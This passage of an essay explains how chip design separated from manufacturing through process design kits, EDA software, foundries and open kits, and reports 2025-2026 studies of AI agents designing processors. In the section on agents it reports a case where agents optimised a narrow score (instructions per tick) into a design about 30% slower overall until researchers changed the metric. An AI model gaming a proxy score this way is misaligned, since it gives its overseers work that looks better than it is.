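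The food industry offers a cleaner comparison. Restaurant chefs used to develop a sauce in their own kitchens, and Nestlé then tried, often several times, to copy the taste with factory ingredients. When Nestlé gave chefs a kit of ingredients already processed on its factory equipment, development time fell from 26 weeks to 3 in field tests. The saving was nearly 90%, and it came from using ingredients that the factory could reproduce exactly. This makes the chip figure of "two-thirds or more" more believable, but the evidence comes from sauces, so the figure is best taken as a reasonable estimate that nobody has shown to be exact.

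Judging by the sales figures, speed seems to have been only part of the benefit, and the new methods probably mostly produced chips that nobody would have designed by hand. Full-custom chips fell from 52% of the market to 20%, but the market grew from $4.7 billion to $13.5 billion, so full-custom sales rose slightly, from about $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion. Sales of the other three types grew nearly fivefold.

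Gate arrays had a drawback, as lambda rules did, because they take up more silicon than chips designed by hand to do the same job. Von Hippel concludes that toolkits are a poor choice when a product needs the highest performance.

### Thin crossing points

Stickiness explains who will do the designing, but not why the boundary between two companies falls where it does in the work. *Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) describes production as a network of tasks, with material, energy and information passing between the people who perform them. For a sale to take place in this network, the parties have to agree on what is changing hands, count or measure it, and pay for it. This is easy at a "thin crossing point", where only a few simple things pass between two groups that each do a great deal of work internally.

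Baldwin's example is a medieval smithy that makes pot hooks for a kitchen. The smiths constantly pass iron, tools and instructions to one another, and the cooks do the same with food, but only the finished hook passes from the smiths to the cooks. Both groups know what a pot hook is, so neither has to understand the other's trade. Selling the hook halfway through forging would be much harder, because the buyer would have to judge a partly forged piece of iron.

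A process design kit is an interface between designers and the fab. The fab sends designers the kit, they send back a layout, and the fab delivers finished wafers. The fab can check the layout against the design rules, and the customer can check the wafers by measuring test structures on them. Without a kit, designers would have to ask the process engineers about every unusual shape.

Another of Baldwin's cases shows how a good specification can miss something. In 1994 a carmaker that wanted a new plastic for its interiors wrote eight requirements, including strength, heat resistance and cost, most of which a laboratory could test. It also wanted a "rich, lustrous appearance", which it couldn't define or measure. The carmaker and the plastics company passed samples back and forth until they solved the problem, and neither counted or charged for that work separately. Chip customers do something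 similar when they negotiate for lines narrower than the kit allows.

Baldwin points out that nobody can write such rules without knowing in detail how the two sides' decisions affect each other. A foundry that does not yet know which layouts will fail in a new process cannot write a complete kit for it, even if it is willing to share everything it knows.

### Moving parts and light

Semiconductor Engineering's article describes two technologies in which foundries had trouble with this. It predates 3 nm chip production, so it describes both technologies at an earlier stage.

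Micro-electro-mechanical devices are tiny mechanical structures in silicon, such as the moving weight in a motion sensor. Their designers compete by inventing new shapes, and a foundry cannot promise in advance that it can make every shape a customer might draw. Its engineers have to work out each one with the customer, which leaves them less time to measure standard parts. The customer then regards the result as its own property, so the foundry may not be able to reuse what it learned for other customers, which keeps von Hippel's *n* close to one.

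Silicon photonics, which guides light through channels on a chip, had some of the same possessiveness but was further along. Designers could agree on common parts, such as rings, junctions that split a beam in two, and gratings that bring light into the chip. Foundries could measure many of these in advance, and simple versions of the usual checks were appearing. But most designers still worked from the underlying physics, as chipmakers once had with single transistors. According to the article, it would be a fairly long time before designers could combine tens of thousands of ready-made optical parts.

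Packages that combine several chips seemed to pose an even worse problem, because the chips came from different suppliers and no company knew enough to write a kit for all of them. Yet the article reported the most recent progress in this area. Foundries entered the packaging business and, with help from design software makers, began to supply "assembly design kits" for whole packages.

Some of the delay in these fields came from ignorance, since nobody knows whether a fab can make a new mechanical shape until somebody tries. But engineers could have described many of these parts well, and much of the delay came from who owned the knowledge and how often anyone could reuse it.

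### Written down under contract

SkyWater's kit is unusual because it is public. Foundries normally give a kit only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. When SkyWater (2023) announced a teaching version of its open kit, it named these agreements and restricted access as a barrier for universities. Foundries have more to protect at the leading edge. A competitor with the kit for a new process could work out the transistors' density and switching speed, perhaps before the first chips go on sale.

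The agreements address the risk that worried Fujitsu. A foundry can give detailed files to many companies and still decide who receives them and how they may use them. It can also refuse a customer altogether. Design knowledge for the newest processes is therefore written down and widely used, but not public.

Teachers and researchers can use substitutes such as ASAP7, a 7 nm kit that a university team developed with the research division of Arm, the processor designer, and released openly in 2021. According to SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs*, it has transistor models, design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, files for extracting parasitics, and libraries of standard cells. A student can use it to take a design to a finished layout, but the chip can't be manufactured because no fab runs the process the kit describes.

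## How software took over the designer's routine work

Most of the files in a process design kit are for software to read. A person can check a few hundred transistors against a rule book, but can't check a few million.

The first design programs were drawing aids. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) traces them to 1971, when Calma delivered a system to Intel that let engineers edit layouts on a minicomputer. Calma's GDS II followed in 1978, and its file format is still the most common way to send a finished layout to the manufacturer. The EDA industry proper began in 1981, when Daisy Systems, Mentor Graphics and Valid Logic Systems started within months of each other. They sold workstations for drawing and simulating circuit diagrams.

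Engineers still chose the gates themselves, but that began to change in 1987, when Synopsys released the first commercial logic synthesis program, which turns a written description of a circuit into gates. Cadence, formed by a merger in 1988, soon led in layout software. Bryant, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI* (2001) that the main steps of the design flow had stayed the same since the late 1980s. Most of those steps still appear in the 2026 primer.

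### One adder, from code to layout file

For example, a block that adds two 32-bit numbers can have three registers. Registers *a* and *b* hold the numbers, and *sum* stores the result. A register changes its contents only when the chip's clock ticks.

In Verilog, the core of this block is a single line, `sum <= a + b;`. Before synthesis tools existed, an engineer would have drawn the gates for every bit. The engineer still has to decide what the block should do, including whether 32 bits are enough, what happens when the total doesn't fit, and whether the addition has to finish within one clock tick.

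Synthesis software then chooses the gates. The simplest adder passes a carry from each bit to the next, so the last bit can't be computed until all the others have been. Faster adders work out several carries at once but need more gates. The software compares such structures and picks standard cells of suitable strength from the library. According to Wong and colleagues, a library for TSMC's 2 nm process has tens of thousands of cells, far too many to compare by hand. Synthesis replaced much of the old skill of logic design, including tricks for saving gates. Engineers still set the targets for speed, area and power, and have to notice when no circuit could meet all three. A separate program proves that the gates compute the same function as the code, and engineers run it again after each later step that changes the gates.

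The next step is the floorplan, which fixes the positions of large memories, connections to the outside and power lines. Software can propose one, but experience matters because a poor floorplan may leave no good place for the rest. Placement software then arranges the adder's cells in rows, which layout designers used to do by eye. *iEDA* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source set of layout tools whose placement program is designed to keep wires short, meet timing targets and avoid congestion.

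The three registers hold 96 bits, and the clock signal has to reach all of them at nearly the same moment. Software builds a tree of wires and amplifiers with nearly equal delays, whose branches people once had to adjust by hand. People still decide how many separate clocks the chip has and which blocks can stop their clocks to save power.

The routing program finds a path for every wire, through as many as 19 layers of metal on a large AI chip, without breaking the design rules. If the wires don't fit, an engineer may have to spread the cells out, move a memory or change the circuit.

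After the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks, other programs look for places where the supply voltage would sag or the current would gradually damage a wire. Engineers once searched large plots for such mistakes. They still have to judge whether a late repair is worth the risk of introducing a new fault. The finished layout is saved as a GDS II file, or in the newer OASIS format, with the shapes for every layer.

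### Checking the timing

Suppose the clock ticks every 1.00 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). After a tick, *a* and *b* take 0.08 ns to send out their new values. The slowest path through the adder takes another 0.80 ns. The result must then be steady for 0.05 ns before the next tick, a requirement called the setup time. The time left over is the slack:

1.00 − 0.08 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.07 ns

The adder meets its target, and would still work with a clock period of 0.93 ns.

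The 0.80 ns is an estimate until the layout exists, because nobody knows how long the wires will be. Bryant and colleagues explain that such estimates worked reasonably well at 0.5 microns and above, when wires had a modest effect on delay. In later processes the wires often dominated the delay, and how much they added depended heavily on the layer the router chose.

If long wires in the routed adder slow its slowest path to 0.90 ns, the slack becomes negative and *sum* could store a wrong number. The software can replace some gates with stronger versions, which drive the wires faster but use more power.

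| Time in ns | Before layout | After routing | With stronger gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock period | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Register delay | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Logic and wires | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Setup time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slack | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

An uneven clock tree can use up this margin. If the tick reaches *sum* 0.03 ns before it reaches *a* and *b*, the slack in the last column falls to zero. Software also looks for signals that arrive too early and disturb a register while it is still storing the previous value, and adds delay to fix them. A company can sell a chip with too little slack at a lower clock speed, but slowing the clock does not fix a signal that arrives too early.

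The timing program adds up delays without feeding any numbers into the adder, so a single pass covers every possible pair of inputs.

### Searching without a person

Slack is a number that measures how well a circuit meets its speed target. A program can swap two cells or strengthen a gate, recalculate the slack, and keep the change if the number improves. It can do this millions of times without an engineer having to judge each change.

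Because speed is not the only aim, engineers combine several measures. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *ORFS-agent*, use a weighted sum:

F = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₙfₙ

Each *f* is a measure such as wire length, and each *α* is its weight. Suppose lower scores are better. Relative to some standard, layout A has a wire length of 1.00 and a clock period of 1.00, while layout B has 0.95 and 1.03. With equal weights, A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.98, so B is better. If the clock period counts double, A scores 3.00 and B scores 3.01, so A is better. The software can do all the searching, but somebody has to choose the weights based on what the chip is for.

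In one example, Ghose and colleagues run 25 versions of a design side by side for at most 30 minutes, each with different settings for the layout tools. At that rate, a team could try about 108,000 versions in three months, which is roughly how long a fab takes to return one design. Big chips need far longer per trial, but a team would still be able to try many more versions in software than in a fab.

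Ghose and colleagues let a language model choose the settings. Averaged over six test cases, it beat an existing statistical tuning program by at most 2.7%, but it needed 40% fewer trials. When a score can be computed quickly, even fairly simple search methods seem to get most of the benefit.

No search is certain to find the best layout. Bryant and colleagues point out that the underlying mathematical problems are almost always of a kind that nobody expects to solve both quickly and exactly, so the tools use shortcuts that usually give good results.

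A design's correctness is harder to score. Trying every pair of inputs to the 32-bit adder would take years, even at 100 billion pairs a second. A program can prove that an adder is correct, but a whole processor is usually too big for that, so engineers simulate huge numbers of random cases. In 2001 most companies counted the errors they found each day and stopped once the number stayed low. A low number could mean that few errors were left, or that the tests had stopped reaching new parts of the design. Bryant and colleagues called simulation a "black art" that could take years to master, partly because beginners had no way to measure their own success. One missed error cost Intel $475 million. It had to recall its Pentium processor in 1994 because the chip gave slightly wrong answers in fewer than one in a billion divisions.

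Engineers now measure how much of the code and how many listed situations their tests have covered. Verification can still take up to 70% of a project's effort, according to Wong and colleagues, and companies use their experience with earlier designs to decide which rare situations to test. Although verification is done entirely on computers, it still depends more on engineers' skill than placement does, probably because nobody has found a complete way to score it.

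### Why digital design suited automation

A program can build a large circuit out of cells only if the cells behave in the circuit as they did in testing. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) describes chips that run on 5 volts and read anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0, and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as a 1. If a wire carrying a 0 picks up 0.3 volts from its neighbour, the next gate still reads a 0 and sends out a clean 0, so the designer can mostly ignore the error.

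Ones and zeros follow the rules of Boolean algebra, so an engineer can state exactly what a block should compute, and a program can often prove that the gates compute it. Without such a statement, someone would have to look at each result and decide whether it was right.

Designers also gave up some freedom. In the usual flow, registers update on a clock signal and cells sit in rows, although a clever engineer could sometimes make a smaller or faster circuit without these restrictions. Bryant and colleagues argue that without them toolmakers would have too many possibilities to support. Mead and Conway had accepted a similar trade-off when they rounded up line widths to fit lambda.

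Whitney, who studied mechanical design at MIT, wanted to know whether other industries could copy these methods. DARPA had funded research by Whitney and others on complex mechanical assemblies, and then urged them to imitate chip design. By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with three million parts into production in three years (900 person-years), while an aeroplane with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years (25,000 person-years).

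The part count overstates how complex chips are, because most of their parts are copies of a few types. But Whitney argues that aircraft designers cannot work with copies in the same way. The casing of a car's automatic transmission holds the oil, keeps the gears in position, carries load and reduces noise. Using a separate standard part for each job would make the transmission too big and heavy, so engineers design the casing from scratch to do all four.

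Mechanical parts also change each other's behaviour. A turbine speeds up or slows down depending on the propeller it drives, so engineers have to design the two together. A logic gate, by contrast, draws so little power from the gate before it that the earlier gate behaves almost as if nothing were attached. Chip designers could avoid this coupling because they only need to move information. Whitney estimates that isolating a turbine from its propeller to the same degree would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

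Unwanted effects are also harder to contain in machines that handle a lot of power. A jet engine's rotor explodes if its balance is off by much more than 0.01%, whereas the 5-volt chip tolerates errors of 10%.

Whitney admits that real chips fall short of this ideal. If designers pack cells tightly or put several hot blocks side by side, they have to check the whole chip for effects that no single cell shows. Timing is a partial exception too, because a cell's delay depends on what it drives.

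The separation also depends on earlier work in the fab. Before a cell can enter the library, process engineers have to solve chemical, optical, thermal and mechanical problems that may occupy hundreds of people. When Whitney asked people in the industry what made chips hard to design, they usually talked about how hard chips were to make.

### Analog design

Analog circuits, such as radio receivers and microphone amplifiers, have no equivalent of the gate that turns 0.3 volts back into 0. An amplifier that multiplies its input by 100 also turns a stray thousandth of a volt into a tenth of a volt and passes it on. Analog stages also load one another, much like Whitney's turbine and propeller, so a designer who changes one often has to adjust the next.

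The aims are also harder to separate. A larger transistor may reduce noise but slow the circuit down, and more current may restore the speed but drain the battery. Two transistors that should behave identically need matching surroundings in the layout, or small variations across the wafer will make them differ. Engineers can write down many of these precautions, and simulators can predict the results, but no standard library of parts covers most of what analog designers need. Software does help with drawing, because kits include adjustable cells that produce a transistor's shapes from the dimensions the designer enters.

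### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were giving the remaining decisions to AI agents, which are language models that run design tools and use the results to choose the next step. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025) describes using agents to design two simple processors. Engineers guided the agents, especially during debugging and synthesis.

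Three months later the start-up Verkor reported that its system had designed a processor with no human help after the initial instructions. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the system a 219-word list of requirements, a reference simulator and manuals for RISC-V, a public set of processor instructions. In 12 hours it produced a layout with the 7 nm academic kit ASAP7. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz in the timing analysis, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and its benchmark score was close to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Nobody can manufacture an ASAP7 design, although the company calls the layout ready for tape-out.

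The agents sometimes misread hardware code as if it ran line by line like ordinary software. In one case they predicted that fewer dependent lines of code would make a circuit faster, then corrected the design when the timing reports showed otherwise. This feedback could not make up for a missing requirement. Without a stated limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to direct such systems.

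In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave a newer version of the system a looser brief, asking for hardware to compress and process the data that a language model keeps in memory while it writes. After 80 hours the system had a design for an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose logic users can configure. For TSMC's 16 nm process, it had only an estimate of the design's area. The brief had specified the device, clock speed and numerical precision.

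The same team reports that its system chose quite different structures for an encryption circuit on an FPGA and in ASAP7. The system had been told that the FPGA version would be too slow in ASAP7 and how to change it, which makes the result less impressive. Krishna and colleagues found that the system sometimes set unrealistic clock speeds or rewrote a circuit when a small change to the layout settings would have been enough. Human review had become the main bottleneck.

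The most thorough test started with BOOM, an open-source processor from Berkeley that people had already spent more than ten years improving. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents study detailed records of the processor's behaviour, propose changes, write the code and test it. In under a month, the agents produced a version that ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast in SkyWater's 130 nm process. It completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle, its clock ran 27% faster, and it took up 33% more area.

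At first the agents' score counted only instructions per tick. One design scored 74% higher than the original, but its slowest path was 2.5 times as long, so the processor would have been about 30% slower overall. After roughly 300 hours the researchers changed the score to actual running time, and the agents began to shorten the slow paths.

People had also spent many months developing the procedure and choosing test programs that represented the full benchmark, and they helped with a few of the hardest bugs. The clock speeds come from synthesis, before placement and routing, so they rely on estimates of the wiring.

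Cui and colleagues then synthesised the improved processor in a commercial 16 nm process. Its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's, which would cut the overall gain to roughly 1.6 times if the number of instructions per tick stayed the same. The agents had adapted the circuit to the delays of an old process and could not correct it for the newer one, because a confidentiality agreement barred them from using the 16 nm kit.

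Benchmarks that count failures show weaker results than these projects, whose teams mostly reported their best designs. The best agent scored 16.6% in a test by Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 layout tasks and found that they were much better at the concepts than at running the tools. Ngai Wong's *IC-Atlas* (2026) reports that in 396 attempts to go from a specification to a layout, agents often lost track of one requirement while improving another and struggled to repair faults that the checks had identified.

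In that last test, 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones passed. The tasks differed, so these results do not show that analog design is easier for agents. But each analog design went through a simulation that included its layout parasitics, which gave the agents a numerical target. So analog design may be easier to automate than its history suggests, at least when engineers can write a circuit's requirements as a list of measurements.

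Toolmakers are already turning agents into products. In September, Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys had announced seven specialised agents and planned to make them generally available by the end of the year.

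## How far chip design opened up

MOSIS could get students' chips made, but a company that wanted to sell chips needed a manufacturer it could rely on for years, at a price that left a profit.

### A manufacturer with nothing of its own to sell

Manufacturers that filled idle machines with outside orders often sold chips that competed with their customers' products. TSMC, founded in 1987, sold no chips of its own, so its customers had less reason to fear that their manufacturer would copy a design or put its own products first.

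The foundry model also suited the economics of fabs. Macher, Mowery and Di Minin point out in *Semiconductors* that a fab has to make large volumes to pay for itself, while demand for any single chip is hard to predict. A foundry makes a wide mix of chips for many customers, so one failed product hurts it less.

According to Macher and colleagues, fabless companies earned just under 4% of the industry's revenue in 1994 and more than 15% in 2004. The research firm IC Insights put the fabless share of integrated-circuit sales at about 35% for 2021. At least 640 fabless companies existed in 2002, 475 of them in the United States. There were probably 300 or more other small ones that the trade association had not verified.

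Foundries had to become good as well as available. In *The Semiconductor Industry's Role in the Net World Order*, Linden, Brown and Appleyard (2003) observed that foundries had caught up with the leading integrated producers in CMOS, the industry's most common process. By then, many products that had once needed a special process could use CMOS too. Qualcomm's mobile phone technology reached the market in 1995, and by 1998 the company was selling roughly $1 billion of chips a year without owning a fab.

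Growth was uneven. Demand for chips exceeded foundry capacity in the mid-1990s, and some design companies had to help pay for new fabs to be sure of getting wafers. Later, funding for start-ups became scarce. Cataldo (2003), in *Fabless model proving less than fab*, reported that 92 fabless companies were founded in 2000, 53 in 2001 and only 5 in 2002. Design tools had not become harder to use in those two years, so the market and investors must have caused most of the fall.

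### Free kits and free tools

These companies used confidential kits. Open kits, which anyone can download, came much later. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists four for processes that a fab actually runs: GlobalFoundries' at 180 nm, SkyWater's and the German institute IHP's at 130 nm, and ICsprout's recent one at 55 nm. Designers can do the main design steps with free programs such as Verilator for simulation, Yosys for synthesis, and OpenROAD for placement and routing.

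The files and programs are free, but making the chips costs money. Efabless, a company that combined many customers' designs on SkyWater's wafers, charged about $10,000 for 100 chips before it closed in March 2025. Later that year, a start-up called wafer.space offered 1,000 chips on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process for $7,000. A university department or a determined hobbyist club can afford that. When Efabless closed, though, its customers lost their usual route to SkyWater's fab, even though the kit was still online.

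Scheffler and colleagues, of ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, have used both open and commercial tools. Their group designed Basilisk, a single-core chip that can run Linux, using only open tools and an open 130 nm kit. For their larger chips they used commercial software, which they say clearly outperforms the free programs. The free simulators handle big designs poorly and don't support some of what engineers use in their tests. Free layout tools are improving, and the group was using them to lay out part of a larger design in a 22 nm process.

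The main obstacle is the manufacturing process, which better software would not change. The industry's leading edge was at 130 nm in about 2001, and Scheffler and colleagues consider even 55 nm too old for their more complex chips. Designers cannot solve this themselves because only a foundry can release the design kit for its own process.

Fast connections to memory and other chips are another gap. These circuits are partly analog, so they need expert designers and have to be designed for one manufacturing process. Open projects often use slower, fully digital connections instead.

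### Three software suppliers

Most commercial designers buy their main tools from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics). The market research firm TrendForce estimated that these companies had 31%, 30% and 13% of worldwide sales in 2024, or about three-quarters in total.

A new supplier of chip design tools needs more than good software. Its tools have to read each foundry's kit and give results that the foundry trusts, so its engineers need access to new processes before those processes are finished. Customers are also reluctant to risk an expensive chip on a tool that few others have used, and part of what they pay for is help from the supplier's engineers. Lu Dai, a vice president at Qualcomm, told Smith (2026), in *Qualcomm’s Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*, that the software for the later, physical steps of design needs experts to debug it. A company without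 such experts has to ask the supplier to send some.

This concentration gave the US government a way to cut off Chinese designers. On 23 May 2025 the Commerce Department began telling the three suppliers that they needed a licence to sell design software to customers in China. Synopsys told its staff there to stop sales and services. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, as part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on rare earth exports. A narrower rule from 2022 stayed in force, covering software for designing transistors whose gate wraps all the way around the channel.

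Forty days were too few to show how well Chinese companies could have managed without the software. But they showed that a skill written into a product used by thousands of companies can still be withdrawn, because suppliers license the software for limited periods and have to update it for each new process. SkyWater could not withdraw its open kit this way, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using and sharing it.

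### The price of going first

The most widely quoted estimates of chip design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies. In about 2018 it put the cost at roughly $50 million for a 28 nm chip and $540 million for a 5 nm one. It later lowered the 5 nm figure to about $416 million and estimated $590 million for 3 nm. Its estimates cover engineers' work on architecture, verification, layout and testing; licensed blocks and prototypes; and the software that runs on the chip, which is one of the largest items.

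These estimates describe a large, complicated chip, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. Many companies also reuse finished work. In a 2010 survey of 62 fabless companies, *Collaborative Innovation in the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Kapoor, 2012) found that they reused about 44% of their design blocks in a new product and 63% in a revised one. The consultancy's figures are probably a better guide to how fast costs rise than to what any one company will pay.

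Even so, designing a chip for the newest processes can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits who can use them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabless IDMs Redefine The Leading Edge* describes how Amazon, Meta, General Motors and Ford began to develop chips for their own use. A cloud company can spread the cost over many servers. Stefan Poledna of TTTech Auto, an automotive software company, doubted that carmakers could do the same, because one model might need a million chips while a chip supplier could sell 30 million to the whole industry. A $500 million design cost would add $500 to each of the carmaker's chips and about $17 to each of the supplier's.

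The first version of a chip also usually needs correcting. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects produced a chip that could go into production without a second version, down from 24% two years earlier. Engineers reported these results themselves, and Siemens EDA, which paid for the survey, sells software for finding such errors. A second version may also need only a small change to the wiring. But the survey method had not changed much, so it probably doesn't explain such a large decline.

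In this series of surveys, the most common cause of these failures has been a mistake in the chip's logic, which would be a mistake in any process. Most of the failures do not seem to come from gaps in the process design kit. A designer can fail even when the kit works perfectly well, because the kit doesn't specify what the chip should do.

### Kits that change while designers use them

A designer who uses a mature process gets a finished kit. At the leading edge, the first customers start designing while the foundry is still developing the process, because waiting for the final rules would bring their chips to market a year or more late. Foundries therefore issue kits in numbered versions. An early version, such as 0.5, contains provisional rules and predictions of how the transistors will behave. Version 1.0 is meant to be stable enough for products.

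The foundry also needs the designers, because it cannot tell from test wafers alone which process would make the best chips. Engineers measure the height of a standard cell in tracks, the parallel lines along which wires can run. If the tracks are 40 nm apart, a 7.5-track cell is 300 nm tall and a 6-track cell is 240 nm tall. The shorter cell takes up 20% less silicon, even though the fab is not printing smaller features.

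But the shorter cell has less room for transistors, so it drives its wires more weakly. It also leaves less room for connections, so the routing program may have to spread the cells apart. If that adds 25% to the area of the block, the saving disappears, since 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00. To measure the actual saving, designers have to lay out a realistic block, such as a processor core, with each kind of cell. The process engineers might then find a way to put a contact directly above the transistor's gate, which frees some space, and the designers redraw the cells and repeat the test. The industry calls this cycle design-technology co-optimisation.

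Some of the adjustment continues after the kit is finished. Dai told Smith that foundries and design teams have to work closely on the newest processes because the cell libraries need tuning for both the design and the yield. Few companies have the skill and money to use a new process first. Others become "fast followers", adopting a process after the pioneers have found many of its problems and benefiting from the pioneers' discussions with the foundry. Dai warned, though, that what engineers learn from one specialised chip may not help with the next.

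Kapoor's survey gives an idea of how much an unfamiliar process affects an ordinary fabless company. The table shows the average number of months a new design takes.

| Stage | Process the company has used before | Process new to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Start of design to first tape-out | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| First tape-out to first working chips | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| First working chips to mass production | 6.3 | 6.9 |
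| Total | 19.2 | 21.8 |

The extra time is about two and a half months, or 13%, and more than half of it comes before tape-out, while the designers are still working with files. This modest delay would surely have been longer if the kits had left out most of what designers needed. But the processes in the survey were new to each company, not necessarily to the foundry, and only 38% of the companies had products at 55 nm or below.

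The same companies reported that foundries told them a lot about current production, future processes and planned capacity, but little about costs. Foundries were heavily involved in planning which technologies to use and much less involved in developing the products. That is roughly what one would expect if the kit gave designers most of what they needed from the foundry, though cooperation varied widely between companies. Although the companies had no fabs, 12% of their engineers on average worked on manufacturing and testing.

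### Intel writes for strangers

Intel had the opposite problem. It had a fab but few users for a design kit. For decades its own designers used in-house software and rules written for them, and they could ask a process engineer when a rule was unclear. In von Hippel's terms, *n* was close to one, so Intel had little reason to write instructions that outsiders could follow.

Intel tried to make chips for other companies in the 2010s but attracted few customers. In 2021 its then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, announced a new strategy that included a foundry business with kits for the industry's standard design software. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Gelsinger said Intel would be "thrilled" to manufacture chips for competitors such as AMD. AMD would then have to give its finished layouts to a company that sells rival processors, a worry that TSMC's customers don't have.

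Intel released version 1.0 of the kit for its 18A process in July 2024. In April 2025 it said its main prospective customers already had an early kit for the next process, 14A, and that several intended to make test chips. Three months later it warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A if it could not win a large outside customer.

So Intel could write down its design rules within a few years once it had a reason to. Persuading customers was harder. Customers can learn from a kit how to design for a process, but they also want to know how many of the chips will work, whether the process will be ready on time, and whether Intel will still offer it when they need the next generation. They usually judge this by a foundry's past record, and Intel had little record as a foundry.

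### Which companies can do without the conversation?

If some chips need more discussion with the fab than others, the companies that make them should be more likely to own a fab. Monteverde (1995), in *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested this idea on relatively young American chip companies. Monteverde predicted that a company would go fabless only if its products needed very little "unstructured technical dialog", the paper's term for conversation between design and fabrication engineers that does not follow a set form. The data supported the prediction, even after Monteverde allowed for rival explanations.

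Young companies are a sensible choice for this test, since an old one may own a fab only because every chip company had one when it started. But the result is a correlation, and owning a fab may partly cause the need for conversation, because a company that already has one may choose products that make use of it. The study also describes the industry in the early 1990s, when kits contained much less.

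Macher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a later period. They thought that managing design and manufacturing together helped most at the leading edge, especially in memory chips. Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, adds that manufacturers that stayed integrated shifted towards innovations that change several parts of the system at once, which a specialised firm would find hard to make alone.

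*Limits to Modularity* (Ernst, 2005) is the most thorough criticism of the idea that design had become separate from manufacturing. It draws on interviews in 2002 and 2003 at 60 companies and 15 research institutions in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China and Malaysia. According to Ernst, designers through most of the 1990s could send off a finished design and usually get back chips with an acceptable yield. This was becoming harder as processes approached 90 nm. Designers had to allow for variations in manufacturing, and foundries asked them to change layouts to improve the yield.

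The written interface had two problems. The rules became so numerous that the technical head of a large mask maker worried no human designer could cope with all of them at 65 nm. They also left out information that others needed. For example, mask makers could not tell which shapes in a layout mattered to the circuit, so they sometimes spent time perfecting shapes that did not.

One proposed remedy was a shared database for designers, mask makers and fabs, but Ernst found two obstacles. Cadence and Synopsys backed rival data formats. Engineers at the software companies also doubted that anyone understood the new processes well enough to say what the database should contain, a problem that would remain even if everyone were willing to share.

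Ernst was arguing partly with the management scholar Henry Chesbrough, who thought that industries move back and forth between separation and integration. Chesbrough's example was the disk drive. Each time engineers invented a new kind of recording head, the disk, electronics and head had to change together, so companies that made both heads and drives got ahead. Once everyone understood the new head, specialists caught up. Ernst agreed that new technology makes the parts depend on each other again, but he expected companies to cooperate more closely rather than return to full integration.

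That prediction has held up well. Lead customers and foundries now develop processes together while remaining separate companies. Ernst's view of who would gain from the change has held up less well. He saw market power shifting to integrated manufacturers and to companies that make whole systems, such as phones, while fabless firms and foundries faced serious difficulties. System makers did become more important, as Amazon's and Meta's chips show, but they mostly had foundries make their chips, and the fabless share of the market roughly doubled between 2004 and 2021.

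Monteverde and Ernst both measured how much talking the written rules could not replace, but neither showed that it had to take place inside one company. A foundry can assign engineers to a large customer for years, and both sides have good reason to continue the arrangement. It can't offer the same attention to hundreds of small customers, and this probably limits access to the newest processes more than ownership does.

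### From 180 nm to 2 nm

Outsiders can use a range of processes between the open kits and the leading edge under contract. Occamy, another chip from Scheffler and colleagues, shows how far a university can get with these processes. It has 432 small processor cores on two pieces of silicon, made in a 12 nm process from GlobalFoundries. The team published its description of the logic, but used layout software from Synopsys, standard cells from Arm, and memory connections from Rambus. Anyone can therefore read the researchers' own design, but would need agreements with several companies to have the same chip made.

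The team has also sketched a 7 nm successor, which it estimates would do 19% more high-precision arithmetic per unit of area than Nvidia's B200 if both used the same process. Nobody has built this chip, and AI chips like the B200 are designed mainly for less precise arithmetic. Still, the estimate suggests that a good academic group can know enough about processor design to compete on some measures, and that the kit, the manufacturing and the budget limit it more than design skill does.

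For mature processes such as 130 nm, chip design is almost literally "widely accessible". A person with a computer can read the rules, learn from other people's layouts, run every step of the design and buy chips for a few thousand dollars. Only the company that collects the designs has to approve the project. The chips will be slow and large by current standards, but that hardly matters for a sensor, a simple controller or a course.

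At the leading edge, chip design is open only in the sense that a company can use the process without owning a fab. The company still needs a foundry that accepts it as a customer, software from a very small group of suppliers, and enough sales to recover a design cost that may run to hundreds of millions of dollars. So few manufacturers operate at this level that a company turned down by one has little choice.

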